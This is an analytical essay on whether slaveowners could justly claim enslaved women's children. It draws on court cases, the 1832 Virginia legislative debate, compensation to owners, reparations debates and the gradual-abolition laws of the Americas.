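The case of Grace James tested whether a slave who had been in England remained free after leaving. She had gone there from Antigua with her mistress, returned with her in 1823, and was living as a slave again when a customs officer seized her in 1825. He alleged that she had been imported illegally, because if England had made her free, nobody could lawfully hold her as a slave in Antigua. The local court returned her to her owner, a Mr Allan, and the Crown appealed. According to Women's Legal Landmarks' *The Slave, Grace*, Lord Stowell ruled in the High Court of Admiralty in London in 1827 that England had no power to change the law of other jurisdictions, and that James had become a slave again when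 she returned to Antigua.

Stowell's ruling follows if English law merely failed to support Allan's title while James was in England. The title was then like a debt that a creditor can collect at home but not abroad. The ruling does not follow if England had made her a free woman, because Allan would then have needed some new event to enslave her, and it seems odd to count a sea voyage as one. Mansfield had said that nothing in English law supported the owner's power, but he had not said how this affected the title, so Stowell could choose the reading that suited Antigua's planters.

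Some courts in American slave states chose the other reading. Louisiana's judges held that an owner who took a slave to live where slavery was illegal freed him and could never "reduce him to slavery" again. Missouri's courts followed a similar rule until 1852, when the state's supreme court abandoned it and ruled that Dred Scott was still a slave. Shaw, in Massachusetts, thought Stowell was probably right, though he did not have to decide the point. The choice of reading also affected descendants. In the 1790s Charles Mahoney of Maryland claimed his freedom because his ancestor Ann Joice had been in England before a colonist brought her to Maryland in the seventeenth century. A jury agreed, but in 1802 Maryland's highest court reversed the verdict, because the colony's law had applied to Joice again as soon as she arrived.

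### Children born on free soil

Mahoney's claim depended on where his ancestor had been. A child born on free soil had a simpler argument, because nobody had ever held valid title to that child. An owner would have had to acquire title at birth, under the law of the birthplace.

In *Commonwealth v. Holloway* (1816), Pennsylvania's supreme court ruled on a child born in Pennsylvania to a woman who had escaped from slavery in another state. The Constitution entitled her owner to get her back, but the judges held that the child was free, because the fugitive clause applied to people who had escaped and the newborn had not. Shaw pointed out that if Pennsylvania had been obliged to apply the law of the mother's home state, the maxim *partus sequitur ventrem* would have made the child a slave. A court in Indiana reached the same result as Pennsylvania's. These decisions protected the child, but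 the owner could still take the mother away and leave her baby behind.

Massachusetts judges said much the same about children born before the state's constitution of 1780. In *Littleton v. Tuttle* they agreed that a Black person born in Massachusetts was born free even if the mother was a slave. The chief justice who reported this admitted that general practice had been the opposite. That is a problem for the theory that custom can create slavery, because if custom had made the mothers slaves, it is hard to see why an equally settled custom had not also made their children slaves.

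The largest group of disputed births was in the Northwest Territory, the land north of the Ohio River, where Congress prohibited slavery in 1787. French settlers already held slaves there, and officials let the settlers keep them. The settlers argued that the 1787 law protected their existing property, and that owning a woman included owning any children she might have later. Kentucky's judges had accepted the same reasoning about Pen's future children when they upheld Samuel Marksberry's deed.

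In 1827 the Missouri Supreme Court declared John Merry free. He was born in Illinois after 1787 to a woman whom settlers had held as a slave before that date. The court reasoned that whatever right the owner had in the mother, a right to the son would have been a new one, and slavery was already illegal when he was born. Indiana's supreme court had gone further in 1820, when it freed Polly, whose mother had been a slave before 1787. It held that the state's 1816 constitution had ended slavery in Indiana completely, so Polly's freedom did not depend on when she was born.

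Illinois took much longer. Joseph Jarrot, whose grandmother had been a slave of the French settlers, sued Julia Jarrot for wages for the work she had made him do. In 1845 the state's supreme court ruled that descendants of the settlers' slaves who had been born since 1787 were free. By then Illinois families had held such people as slaves for more than fifty years without legal title.

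## Did money spent on people justify owning their children?

Slaveowners argued that the money they spent on enslaved people justified owning those people's children. They had bought enslaved women and paid to raise the women's children under laws that made those children their property. Courts in the free states could mostly ignore this argument, because no law there gave the owner a title. In a slave state he had one, so opponents of slavery had to explain why he should lose it and say whether anyone owed him compensation. Virginia's legislators had this debate for two weeks in January 1832, about children who would not be born for at least eight years.

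### The Virginia debate

In August 1831 Nat Turner led a slave rebellion in Southampton County, Virginia, and that winter the House of Delegates received petitions for emancipation. On 11 January William Goode moved to drop the subject. Thomas Jefferson Randolph, the former president's grandson, proposed that the House consider putting a plan to the voters. Children born to enslaved women from 4 July 1840 would become the property of the state, men at twenty-one and women at eighteen. The state would then hire them out until they had earned the cost of removing them from the United States. Randolph offered owners no compensation, but they could avoid the loss by selling the children out of Virginia before they reached those ages. According to *Can These Be The Sons of Their Fathers* (1997), a Virginia Tech thesis on the debate, the plan encouraged such sales.

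James Gholson of Brunswick County attacked the plan the next day as confiscation. In *Speech by James Gholson, January 12, 1832*, he said his constituents had always thought a landowner had a right to his land's yearly profits, the owner of an orchard to its fruit, the owner of brood mares to their foals, and "the owner of female slaves, to their increase". He called the maxim *partus sequitur ventrem* wise and just, because a master relied on it when he excused a pregnant woman from work, had her nursed, and brought up her child. He also said this increase made up much of Virginia's wealth.

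Charles Faulkner, who owned one slave himself, asked how anyone could define an owner's right to children who might or might not exist in ten years. According to the chapter *What Shall be Property?* of the same thesis, he called property "the creature of civil society", which owners could keep only while it did not endanger the public. William Ballard Preston argued that a slave, unlike a horse or an ox, was property only because of a statute. In *Speech by William Preston, January 16, 1832*, he concluded that a legislature with the power to declare what is property could also declare what is not. Lord Mansfield had reasoned similarly in Somerset's case, but Preston applied the argument inside a slave state.

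Preston also said that a slave had a natural right to regain his liberty. Few other delegates appealed to the slaves' rights. Most of the plan's supporters argued that slavery endangered white people and damaged the economy, and they expected the freed people to leave.

John Thompson Brown, in *On the Abolition of Slavery*, answered Faulkner's point about the unborn on 18 January. Brown said that a man already has a right to next year's interest on his money, although the interest does not exist yet. He added that nobody can free an unborn child any more than own one. He argued that the owner's right arises at the instant of birth, so a law freeing the child would take away something the owner had just acquired. This last step fails because the owner acquires nothing if the legislature has repealed the rule granting ownership at birth before the child is born.

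Brown's point about prices was better. He compared an owner's interest in his slaves to permanent ownership of land, and said that Randolph's plan would reduce it to a right of use that ended when the slaves then living died. Suppose a woman's work brings her owner $12 a year after expenses for thirty years. At 6% interest, that income is worth about $165 today. If a buyer pays $200 for her, the other $35 is for the children she may have. Randolph's plan would eliminate much of that $35 as soon as it passed, even if her first child was years away.

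Owners would therefore have lost money in 1832, but that loss does not show that they were entitled to what they had paid for. Shares in a smuggling business also lose value when the government hires more customs officers, and this does not give the shareholders a right to smuggle.

On 25 January the House resolved, by 65 votes to 58, that it was inexpedient to legislate against slavery for the time being. Governor John Floyd then asked Thomas Roderick Dew, a professor at the College of William and Mary, to write about the issue. In *Review of the Debate in the Virginia Legislature* (1832), Dew answered the charge that slavery was wrong in the abstract by saying that the matter depended on circumstances. He argued that ending it would do greater harm to both masters and slaves, and that Virginians had not committed the "original sin" of introducing it.

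Dew assumed that the state had to pay an owner the full value of any slave it freed. *Professor Dew on Slavery*, a reprint of his essay, lists about 470,000 slaves in Virginia, worth roughly $100 million, or nearly a third of the state's wealth. Merely to stop the Black population from growing, he calculated, the state would have to buy and send away 6,000 people a year, at $200 each plus $30 for the voyage. This would cost $1.38 million a year, while the state's annual budget was only $450,000, according to the thesis chapter *Toward a Positive Good*. Dew added that Virginia already sold more than 6,000 people a year to other states, so its government would first have to outbid the slave traders.

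These sums suggest that owners who demanded full payment were in effect demanding a veto over state action. Faulkner had said during the debate that anyone who insisted on full value, then or later, was denying the state any right to act.

### Buying in good faith

The simplest of the owners' arguments begins with the purchase of the mother:

1. The owner, or someone he inherited from, honestly paid a fair price for the mother.
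2. An honest buyer owns what he paid for and whatever it produces.
3. So he owns her child.

Brown used a version of this argument to answer British critics of slavery. He said the British had sold Virginians their slaves and "assumed a vender's responsibility", so they could not question the Virginians' title to them. Dew agreed that the colonists had merely bought the slaves British merchants brought them.

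Abolitionists answered that nobody can sell what he does not own. If a thief sells a horse to an honest buyer, the buyer normally has to return it and can only try to recover his money from the thief. An African captor who had no right to his prisoner could not sell that right to a slave trader, and the trader could not sell it to a planter, however many honest buyers came afterwards. In its founding declaration of 1833, the American Anti-Slavery Society reasoned that freeing slaves took no property from their masters, because it restored the slaves to their rightful owners, themselves. Brown's remark about the seller's responsibility supports the abolitionists, because a seller who guarantees his title owes the buyer a refund if the title is bad. The planters' complaint was therefore against Britain.

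The law does make exceptions for honest buyers. Under an old English rule, for example, someone who bought stolen goods in an open market could keep them. But such rules decide whether the owner or the buyer must bear a loss that a thief has caused. They don't justify making a person property to spare the buyer that loss. The buyers' honesty is also doubtful. To show that Virginians were blameless, Dew quoted the 1772 petition in which their assembly told the king that importing slaves "hath long been considered a trade of great inhumanity". Anyone who bought a newly imported African after that had reason to know the trade was inhumane.

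This reply holds only if the original capture gave the captor no title. A Virginia court would have answered that Virginia's statutes gave the buyer good title, whatever had happened in Africa. The abolitionists needed a claim about natural rights because the rule about stolen goods could not by itself defeat a title the legislature had created.

### The cost of bringing up a child

Gholson's second argument concerned the child directly. He argued that whoever pays to bring something into being is entitled to it, so the child belonged to the owner, who had fed and clothed the child and lost some of the mother's work. Maryland's judges had used similar reasoning to decide which of two owners should get a child, and Gholson extended it to justify owning the child at all.

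Even if the first premise is true, the expense justifies at most a claim for repayment, which ends once the child has worked off the debt. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economists Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman estimated that planters on average recovered the cost of rearing a slave by the time the slave was about twenty-seven. Critics thought planters took far more of what slaves produced than this estimate implied, which would make the age lower. On either view, the owner had no claim for repayment from a person of forty, and still less from that person's children.

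The first premise is doubtful too. Brown told the House that owners got the "necessaries of life" from their slaves' labour, with a surplus of more than $4 million a year for export. If so, enslaved people, often including the child's own parents, had produced the food that the master claimed credit for providing. He had also prevented the parents from supporting the child. Free parents also spend a great deal on their children, but no one thinks this entitles them to sell their children.

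### Relying on the law

Brown knew that many people considered slaves an unprofitable or unrighteous investment. But "whether it be for good or for evil, the investment is made", he said, and he compared it to money in bank stock. This is an argument from reliance:

1. For generations, the law had assured owners that their slaves' children would belong to them.
2. Owners had spent their savings on the strength of that assurance.
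3. A government should not make people bear the loss when it withdraws an assurance they relied on.
4. So Virginia had to leave the children enslaved or pay for them.

Of the four arguments, this makes the best case for paying owners, because it does not require slavery to be just. A state that had encouraged its citizens to buy slaves, taxed them on the slaves and enforced the sales in its courts could hardly put all the blame on the buyers. Taxpayers who owned no slaves had also profited from slavery.

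It still does not justify keeping the child. The child had promised the owner nothing, so if anyone owed the owner compensation, it was the state. Premise 3 is also too strong as a general rule, because governments often reduce the value of investments without compensating investors, for example when they lower a tariff or ban a dangerous product. Faulkner drew a similar distinction, arguing that a state should pay for land it takes for a road but not for property it removes because the property is harming the public.

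The American Anti-Slavery Society added in its declaration that if the country paid anyone, it should pay the slaves. Lysander Spooner, a Massachusetts lawyer, argued in his *Plan for the Abolition of Slavery* (1858) that slaves had a natural right to compensation from their owners' property. An owner could lose the money he had spent on a woman, but she had lost the wages of her whole working life. If there was not enough money to compensate both, her claim seems much stronger.

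### Was slave property constitutionally protected?

Gholson argued that Virginia could not free slaves, or children who would otherwise belong to the slaves' owners, without paying the owners. He reasoned that slaves were private property, and that the Fifth Amendment to the federal Constitution and a clause in Virginia's constitution both barred the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation.

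Preston answered that the Fifth Amendment restricted only the federal government, as the U.S. Supreme Court held a year later in *Barron v. Baltimore*. He also argued that Virginia's clause covered only things that were property at common law, and so did not include slaves. Brown replied that the clause referred to "property" without exceptions, and that slaves were already property by statute when Virginia adopted it. A Virginia court would probably have read the clause as Brown did.

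Brown conceded that slave property, like property in land, was "purely conventional", a matter of agreement among the citizens, and he thought nobody would claim it was founded in nature. William Brodnax, who chaired the committee on slavery, had come close to claiming this a few days earlier, when he traced the owners' right to "immutable principles of justice" older than any government. Brown's position was more modest, but it made slavery easier to abolish, because citizens who have agreed to a rule can also agree to change it, if necessary by amending their constitution.

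In 1857 Chief Justice Taney made a similar argument against the Missouri Compromise of 1820, in which Congress had banned slavery from a large part of the western territories. He wrote in *Dred Scott* that an act which deprived a citizen of his property merely because he had brought it into a territory "could hardly be dignified with the name of due process of law". Taney was treating a ban on bringing slaves into a place as if it were the same as seizing them from their owner. In dissent, Justice Benjamin Curtis pointed out that by this reasoning the 1787 ban on slavery north of the Ohio had also been unlawful.

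Taney also claimed that the Constitution expressly affirmed a right of property in slaves. Sean Wilentz disputes this in *No Property in Man* (2018), arguing that the delegates who drafted the Constitution in 1787 made large concessions to slaveholders but deliberately kept the idea of property in people out of national law. They wrote of "persons" held to service, and James Madison thought it wrong to admit the idea "that there could be property in men". Slavery thus remained a matter of state law, and Wilentz thinks this later helped politicians such as Abraham Lincoln argue that Congress could keep slavery out of the territories.

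Historians who consider the Constitution proslavery, such as Paul Finkelman and David Waldstreicher, focus more on its effects. It gave slaveholding states extra seats in Congress, protected the slave trade until 1808 and helped owners recover fugitives. A delegate could also have avoided the word "slave" out of embarrassment, without meaning to limit slavery.

As Wilentz argues, Taney was wrong to say that the Constitution "expressly" affirmed a right of property in slaves, and the Constitution's wording gave slavery's opponents a basis for argument. But that wording did not help a child born to an enslaved woman in Virginia. As Brown explained, an owner there could accept that the Constitution did not itself define slaves as property. He only had to show that Virginia did, and then claim the protection the Constitution gave to all property.

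### Do people own themselves?

The most fundamental abolitionist reply to all four arguments was self-ownership, the view that each person holds from the start the rights over their own body and labour that an owner would claim. If this view is correct, neither the buyer nor the person who pays for a child's upbringing can become the child's owner, because those rights already belong to the child.

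John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) states that "every man has a property in his own person" and that nobody else has any right to it. Locke allowed the enslavement of captives taken in a just war, and he had invested in the slave trade. But he argued that even a just conqueror gains no power over the captives' children, because they have done nothing wrong. Virginia's defenders of slavery relied on Locke's high regard for property, but his theory contradicted their claim to own the children of enslaved people.

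Theodore Weld, an American abolitionist, used the owners' favourite comparison against them in *The Bible Against Slavery* (1837). He argued that a man's right to himself is the original right from which all his other rights come. He compared a man's powers to the principal of a loan and what the man produces to the interest, and concluded that both belong to the man. Brown had compared slaves' children to interest, but had assumed that the master owned the principal. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, made a similar argument about himself in an open letter of 1848 to Thomas Auld, his former master. He wrote that they were two separate persons and that in leaving he had taken only what belonged to him.

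Babies cannot make decisions about their bodies or their labour, so if self-ownership requires that ability, nobody owns a baby at birth and somebody else might claim it first. The usual answer is that people can have a right before they are able to use it. A two-year-old can inherit a house, which a guardian manages for the child's benefit. A guardian can look after the child's right to itself in the same way, without gaining any right to sell the child. Locke similarly derived parents' authority from their duty to care for their children, and thought it ended when the children grew up.

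Libertarians such as Robert Nozick hold that people own themselves and therefore own what they make from materials that belong to them. In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued that, on this theory, a mother should own her child because she makes it out of her own body and food. Since everyone has a mother, nobody would start life owning themselves. A libertarian can reasonably reply that a person's right to themselves overrides the claims of whoever made them, but this is an extra premise. Without it, the theory supports the mother's claim to own her child.

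Slavery contracts raise the opposite problem. If I own myself as I own a horse, I ought to be able to sell myself. Nozick accepted this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), writing that a free system would allow it. John Stuart Mill had argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be free to give up freedom altogether. Judge Green had rejected self-ownership entirely in *Maria v. Surbaugh* for this reason. But even Nozick's view would not justify slavery by birth, because a parent who owned herself could at most sell herself, and her baby would have agreed to nothing.

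Abolition requires only that nobody can own another person, not that people own themselves. The weaker claim does not imply the stronger, because some things have no owner. Immanuel Kant held that a human being cannot be anyone's property, not even his own, because he is a person and not a thing. The weaker claim defeats the arguments from purchase and upbringing just as well, and it avoids the problem that people who own themselves could sell themselves.

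An argument against owning people does not by itself rule out forcing them to work. In Somerset's case, John Dunning claimed only a master's right to service, not ownership of the man. To rule out such forced labour, abolitionists also had to argue that nobody may compel another person to work merely because of that person's birth or the money someone has spent on them. People can accept this whether or not they think human beings own themselves.

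### What governments paid

Most governments that compensated anyone paid the owners. Under its 1833 act, Britain paid them £20 million, around 40% of the government's yearly spending, for about 800,000 people. This was less than half of what the commissioners thought the slaves were worth, but owners also got several more years of work from most of those over six, who had to stay on as apprentices. Britain also paid owners for younger children, who became free at once. These children had done little or no work, so the government was paying for what their owners had expected to get from them later. The act described the money as compensation for the loss of the owners' "right" to the slaves' services.

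Haiti had to pay for a freedom its people had already won. In 1825 King Charles X of France sent warships and demanded 150 million francs for the former colonists in return for recognising Haiti's independence. The Haitian government had to borrow in Paris to make the first payment, and in 1838 France reduced the total to 90 million. Former slaves and their children thus paid the families who had once claimed to own them, largely through taxes on coffee. (Russia's former serfs also paid their lords, though officially only for land.)

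Congress abolished slavery in Washington, D.C., on 16 April 1862 and paid loyal owners for the roughly 3,000 people freed, up to an average of $300 per person. Some of the claimants were free Black people who had bought their own relatives. The freed people could receive up to $100 each, but only if they agreed to emigrate.

The country then reversed its policy. In 1865, the Thirteenth Amendment ended slavery without compensating owners, even in Kentucky and Delaware, which had stayed in the Union. Section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment, ratified in 1868, barred the federal government and the states from paying "any claim for the loss or emancipation of any slave" and declared all such claims illegal and void, although owners had relied on the law for generations.

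Paying an owner does not have to mean accepting his title. In 1846 Douglass's British friends bought his freedom from the Auld family for £150, and some abolitionists complained that this recognised the Aulds' right to sell him. Douglass defended the purchase as a ransom, which a family can pay without admitting that the kidnapper owns the child. A government could also have paid a ransom, to free people sooner or without a war. Britain's act is hard to read as one, because Parliament wrote the owners' right into the text.

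### Reparations and General Recommendation 40

Some former slaves had asked for compensation long before this. In 1783 Belinda Sutton petitioned the Massachusetts legislature for a pension from her former owner's estate, in return for her unpaid work. The question of what governments owe slaves' descendants is still open. In August 2026 the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination, the UN expert body that monitors the 1965 convention against racial discrimination, published *General recommendation No. 40 on reparatory justice*. The committee notes that France, Britain and the United States compensated owners, while freed people received neither compensation nor support. It concludes that states must provide comprehensive reparatory measures for people of African descent, which may include money, apologies, open archives and changes to institutions.

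States have objected that slavery and the slave trade were lawful at the time. Under the intertemporal principle, a state breaks international law only if it violates a duty that bound it when it acted. Many governments were already wary of the subject. Britain and the European Union abstained in March when the General Assembly adopted its resolution condemning the enslavement of Africans, according to Reuters' *UN committee says countries must consider reparations for slave trade* (2026).

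The committee mainly answers that the duty comes from the present convention. It argues that a state that has joined the convention must deal with racial discrimination today, including discrimination that slavery left behind, whatever the law was in 1750. This is a good but limited answer. It does not make any past act illegal retroactively, and the committee concedes that the lasting effects of a finished wrong are not by themselves a continuing breach. But it can support only remedies for present discrimination, and does not show that a state owes anyone an ancestor's unpaid wages.

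The committee also argues that slavery violated some of the law of its own time, and that later rules against slavery and racial discrimination are so fundamental that states cannot rely on the older law. The second claim is weaker because a rule that became fundamental in the twentieth century does not obviously apply to acts in the eighteenth. Blackburn (2026), in *UN racial discrimination committee presents legal case for broad slavery reparations*, notes that the committee's findings are not legally binding, though courts may use them to interpret the convention. Claimants have so far had little success in court. In 2023 France's highest civil court rejected a claim by people from Martinique, partly because they had sued too late.

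In 1833 British slave owners argued that they should be compensated because they had relied on laws that made slavery legal, and Parliament agreed. Governments now cite the same legality as a reason not to pay reparations. These positions are legally consistent, since Parliament chose to compensate the owners and no international court required it to. But if Britain owed something to the owners for relying on its slave laws, it is hard to see why, morally, it owed nothing to the people enslaved under them.

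## What did laws that freed only later-born children achieve?

Several northern American states and many of the new Latin American republics passed free-womb laws, which declared free every child born to an enslaved woman after a set date but usually made the child work for the mother's owner into adulthood. This labour, rather than cash, made up most of the owner's compensation. The mother and any children she already had remained enslaved. The laws ended the rule that a child took the mother's status, but the child still owed years of service because the mother was enslaved.

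Pennsylvania's assembly passed the first American law of this kind on 1 March 1780, by 34 votes to 21, according to the Pennsylvania Historical and Museum Commission's *An Act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery*. Under the act's fourth section, reprinted in American Legal History to the 1860s' *The Pennsylvania Gradual Abolition Act, 1780*, whoever would otherwise have owned a later-born child got the child's service until the age of twenty-eight, on the terms that applied to servants indentured for four years. The owner could sell those years of service but not the person for life. Owners also had until 1 November 1780 to register the slaves they already held, and lost any they failed to register.

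### One child's case

Suppose a registered slave in Lancaster County had a son in 1779 and a daughter, Dinah, in June 1781. The son was a slave for life. Dinah was legally free but had to work for her mother's owner until June 1809. If he sold her remaining time when she was fifteen, she had to work for the buyer. At twenty-eight she could leave with her freedom dues (the tools and other goods a servant received at the end of a term), but her mother and brother remained slaves.

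If the owner freed the mother early, the child still had to serve. New Jersey Women's History describes one such family under that state's law. Hannah Thomson freed Ann and Rufus Johnson in 1828, when they were in their late thirties, but kept her claim to their four children. Although the children had been free from birth, they could not go where they liked. Matilda, aged three, owed service until she was twenty-one, and George, aged nine, until he was twenty-five.

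### The statutes compared

| Law | Children born free from | Service until | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, 1780 | March 1780 | 28 | Loopholes closed in 1788 |
| Connecticut, 1784 | March 1784 | 25 | 21 for children born after August 1797; slavery abolished in 1848 |
| Rhode Island, 1784 | March 1784 | 21 (men) or 18 (women), if the town bound them out | Owners, not towns, paid for upkeep from 1785 |
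| New York, 1799 | July 1799 | 28 (men) or 25 (women) | 21 for children born after the act of 1817; remaining slaves free in 1827 |
| New Jersey, 1804 | July 1804 | 25 (men) or 21 (women) | Remaining slaves became "apprentices" in 1846 |
| Chile, 1811 | October 1811 | No service | Slavery abolished in 1823 |
| Argentina, 1813 | January 1813 | 20 (men) or 16 (women), or marriage | Slavery abolished by the constitution of 1853 |
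| Gran Colombia, 1821 | July 1821 | 18 | Raised in Venezuela (1830) and New Granada (1842) |
| Spain's Moret Law for Cuba and Puerto Rico, 1870 | September 1868 | 22, with half pay from 18 | Slavery abolished in Puerto Rico in 1873 and Cuba in 1886 |
| Brazil, 1871 | September 1871 | 21, or 8 if the owner took a bond | Slavery abolished in 1888 |

The length of service these laws required had little to do with the number of slaves in a place. Pennsylvania had about 7,000 slaves and required twenty-eight years, while Brazil had about 1.5 million and required twenty-one. An early draft of the Pennsylvania bill would have freed women at eighteen and men at twenty-one, but the assembly raised both ages. The terms seem to have been set by bargaining, and later legislatures could renegotiate them.

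When a child was released depended partly on who held power at the time. Connecticut and New York shortened the service for children born later. Venezuela, which had left Gran Colombia, raised the age of release from eighteen to twenty-one before any of the children had turned eighteen. New Granada, roughly modern Colombia, let officials bind those who had reached eighteen to a master until they were twenty-five. In Antioquia, one of its provinces, an 1814 law had allowed officials to refuse full freedom to young people they judged immoral.

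### Brazil's choice at the age of eight

Brazil's law required the mother's owner to raise the child to the age of eight. The owner could then either hand the child to the government for 600 mil-réis or keep the child's labour until the child turned twenty-one. By the mid-1880s owners had registered about 400,000 of these children and handed over fewer than 200.

The terms of payment help to explain this. The government paid in bonds that yielded 6% a year and expired after thirty years without repaying the principal. The owner received 36 mil-réis a year for thirty years, which at 6% interest was worth about 496 mil-réis at the start. To do better by keeping the child, he needed to make about 56 mil-réis a year, after upkeep, for the next thirteen years. Almost all coffee planters must have expected a healthy teenager to bring in more than that.

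Children could also buy out their remaining years of service at an assessed price, or someone else could pay for them. No child served the full term, because the oldest were only sixteen when Brazil abolished slavery in 1888.

### What the owners lost

To estimate the cost of the northern American laws, Fogel and Engerman (1974), in *Time on the Cross*, started from the prices of slaves. A man's price reflected the value of his future labour, after the cost of his keep and allowing for interest and the risk of death. A woman's price had a second part, for the children she might have:

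Price of a woman = value of her own future labour + (B × expected future births, discounted in the same way)

A newborn's value to the owner was the child's expected lifetime earnings minus the cost of upbringing, both discounted to birth. A free-womb law reduced this value but left the value of the mother's own labor unchanged, since she remained a slave.

How far such a law reduced B depended on the age at which it freed the children. At the break-even age, a child's labour had just repaid the upbringing, with interest. Fogel and Engerman put this age at twenty-six for men in the older slave states around 1850. If a law freed children at that age, B was zero, and the owner lost exactly the second part of the mother's price. That part was 10% of the price of a nine-year-old girl and 13% of the price of a twenty-year-old woman, and it fell to nothing by age fifty. The average was about 10%.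 Women made up 43% of the total value of slaves, so owners as a group lost about 4.3% of what their slaves were worth.

The same work reports separate estimates for three states: 3.7% in Pennsylvania, 4.3% in New York and 6.2% in New Jersey, which released people youngest. Fogel and Engerman, who also published a companion article titled "Philanthropy at Bargain Prices", think even these figures are too high. Slave prices between 1780 and 1804 suggest that a newborn may have been worth roughly nothing to an owner, in which case release at twenty-six cost him nothing. An owner who had to release a servant at twenty-eight also had a reason to work the servant harder and spend less on food and care, because he would not bear the cost of ruined health later.

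The weakest step is the explicit assumption that a break-even age from the cotton South of 1850 also applied to Pennsylvania in 1780. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact age. If owners lost about a twentieth of their capital and taxpayers paid little, the people in service bore most of the cost of ending slavery this way, the mothers by remaining slaves and the children through their work.

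Goldin (1973), in *The Economics of Emancipation*, cites figures showing that girls began to earn more than their yearly keep at about seven and a half, and boys a year later. The rest of their term went to repaying the owner for the early years, and how long that took depended heavily on the interest rate. Suppose an owner spent $15 a year more on Dinah than her work brought in until she was eight, and cleared $21 a year from her after that. At 10% interest, the return Goldin thinks slaveowners usually earned, Dinah would have repaid him at twenty-six. At 6% she would have repaid him at seventeen, and with no interest before fourteen. A break-even age calculated at 10% thus assumes that the owner was entitled to earn as much on a free child's upbringing as he did on slaves.

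### Payments for "abandoned" children

The New York Legislature's *An Act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery* (1799) also allowed an owner to abandon his right to a child's service by giving notice within a year of the birth. The child then counted as a pauper, whom the local overseers of the poor could bind out to a master. Until they did, the state would pay up to $3.50 a month for the child's support.

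Under the act, the overseers could place the child with the owner who had just given it up. *Chapter 13* (2007), from a history of slavery in New York, explains that owners took abandoned children back as boarders and collected the monthly payments. It calls this a disguised form of compensated abolition that legislators included to win over slavery's supporters. Full payments came to $42 a year, so an owner who boarded a child from its first birthday to its fourth could receive $126.

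The surviving records do not always show what happened to a child marked "abandoned." According to the New York Slavery Records Index's *Birth registrations and abandonments*, the owner may have taken the baby from its mother and given it to the overseers, or the child may have stayed in the house and the owner given up only its future service.

Goldin reports Engerman's explanation of why New York and New Jersey chose the ages they did for freeing children. If the law freed children too young, each newborn would cost the owner more than the child would earn him, and he would abandon the child. If it freed them late, few would be abandoned but all would serve longer. Setting the age so that a child's earnings just covered the owner's costs would keep both problems small. A careful legislator might have wanted this, but the boarding payments would have undone it, because they made abandonment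 profitable even for an owner who would not have lost money by keeping the child.

New York reduced the payments in 1802 and stopped accepting abandoned children in 1804. New Jersey had copied the scheme, paying up to $3 a month. The New Jersey Digital Legal Library's *The Law of Slavery in New Jersey* records that the legislature ended new abandonments in 1806 and the payments in 1811.

### Sale to the slave states

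A slave or bound child was worth more in a state where slavery had no end date. Pennsylvania's 1788 act therefore banned taking slaves and servants out of the state without their consent. It also banned sending pregnant women away so that their children would be born slaves. In 1801, New York banned taking slaves or servants out of the state to sell them, according to Teaching Legal History's *Gradual Abolition Laws, Race, and Freedom in the Early Republic* (2024).

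New Jersey's 1812 law allowed a person to be taken out of the state if that person agreed. In 1818 Jacob Van Wickle, a county judge, helped send dozens of Black people to Louisiana by certifying their consent, although some were babies. The legislature tightened the law that November.

Nobody knows how many people owners sold south. Goldin notes that New York had 20,343 slaves in 1800 and 10,088 in 1820. If their number had grown by a fifth each decade, there would have been about 19,000 more in 1820, and Goldin suggests that owners had freed them, abandoned them as children or smuggled them away. That figure overstates the smuggling because the assumed growth rate includes births, and no child born in New York after July 1799 was legally a slave.

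The figures in Fogel and Engerman are better evidence because they include free Black people, so the totals fall when a slave is sold to Louisiana but not when one is freed. New York's Black population grew by about 25% a decade between 1790 and 1810, then shrank by 2.4% in the next ten years. In New Jersey, growth fell from about 15% to 7%. Some of the change may be due to free people moving elsewhere, but the southern Black population kept growing by about 30% a decade, and Fogel and Engerman conclude that northern owners were probably selling slaves on a substantial scale. If so, northern slavery declined partly because owners sold people who remained enslaved elsewhere.

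Some people who were taken away went to court. In *Spotts v. Gillaspie*, a woman in Virginia sued under Pennsylvania's act for her freedom and her descendants', and won at trial. Under the usual rule, a child took the mother's status, so her descendants had a claim to freedom if she had been born free.

### Could owners bind the servants' children too?

Suppose Dinah had a daughter in 1803, six years before the end of her own service. The act gave an owner the service of any child who would have been a slave "in case this act had not been made". Without the act, both Dinah and her daughter would have been slaves, so some owners concluded that the daughter had to serve until 1831. On that reading, if the daughter had a child at twenty-two, that child would serve until 1853, and a grandchild born in 1847 would serve until 1875.

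Owners registered children on this theory for decades before anyone challenged it in court, according to Afrolumens Project's *Miller v. Dwilling, September 26, 1826*, which reprints the lawyers' arguments. Alfred Dwilling challenged it in Washington County in 1824. His grandmother was a registered slave, his mother was bound until twenty-eight, and John Miller claimed that Dwilling was bound to him until the same age.

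Miller's lawyer argued that the legislature had meant to abolish slavery for life but not service until age twenty-eight, which compensated a master for supporting the child and for losing some of the mother's work while the child was young. Dwilling's lawyer replied that if each generation inherited the obligation to serve, Pennsylvania had kept slavery forever in a qualified form rather than abolishing it.

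The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania freed Dwilling in *Miller v. Dwilling*. Chief Justice William Tilghman wrote that Miller's reading would create a servitude that could continue "from generation to generation to the end of the world", and that he would need clear words to accept it. The act put children like Dwilling's mother on the same footing as servants indentured for four years, and nobody thought such a servant's children owed anything. Tilghman also pointed out that the owners' test, whether a child would have been a slave without the act, would become impossible to apply. For a child born a century later, a court would have to know whether anyone would have freed one of the child's ancestors in the meantime. The father had to pay for the child's upkeep if he could, and otherwise the overseers of the poor did.

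Tilghman admitted that the act was badly drafted and that learned lawyers disagreed about it. His reading is still the better one, because an act for the gradual abolition of slavery should eventually end it. He also inferred that the legislators of 1780 did not think anyone could have a complete property right in a person who did not yet exist. They respected owners' claims to living slaves but felt free to do as they thought best about the unborn. Virginia's slaveholders rejected the same distinction six years later.

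The ruling ended Dinah's daughter's service when she was twenty-three, five years early. It did not give back the years that others like her had already served. Brazil's legislators avoided the problem in the statute itself. An owner had to look after any children born to a girl during her service, but that duty ended when her service did, and he gained no right to a term of service from them.

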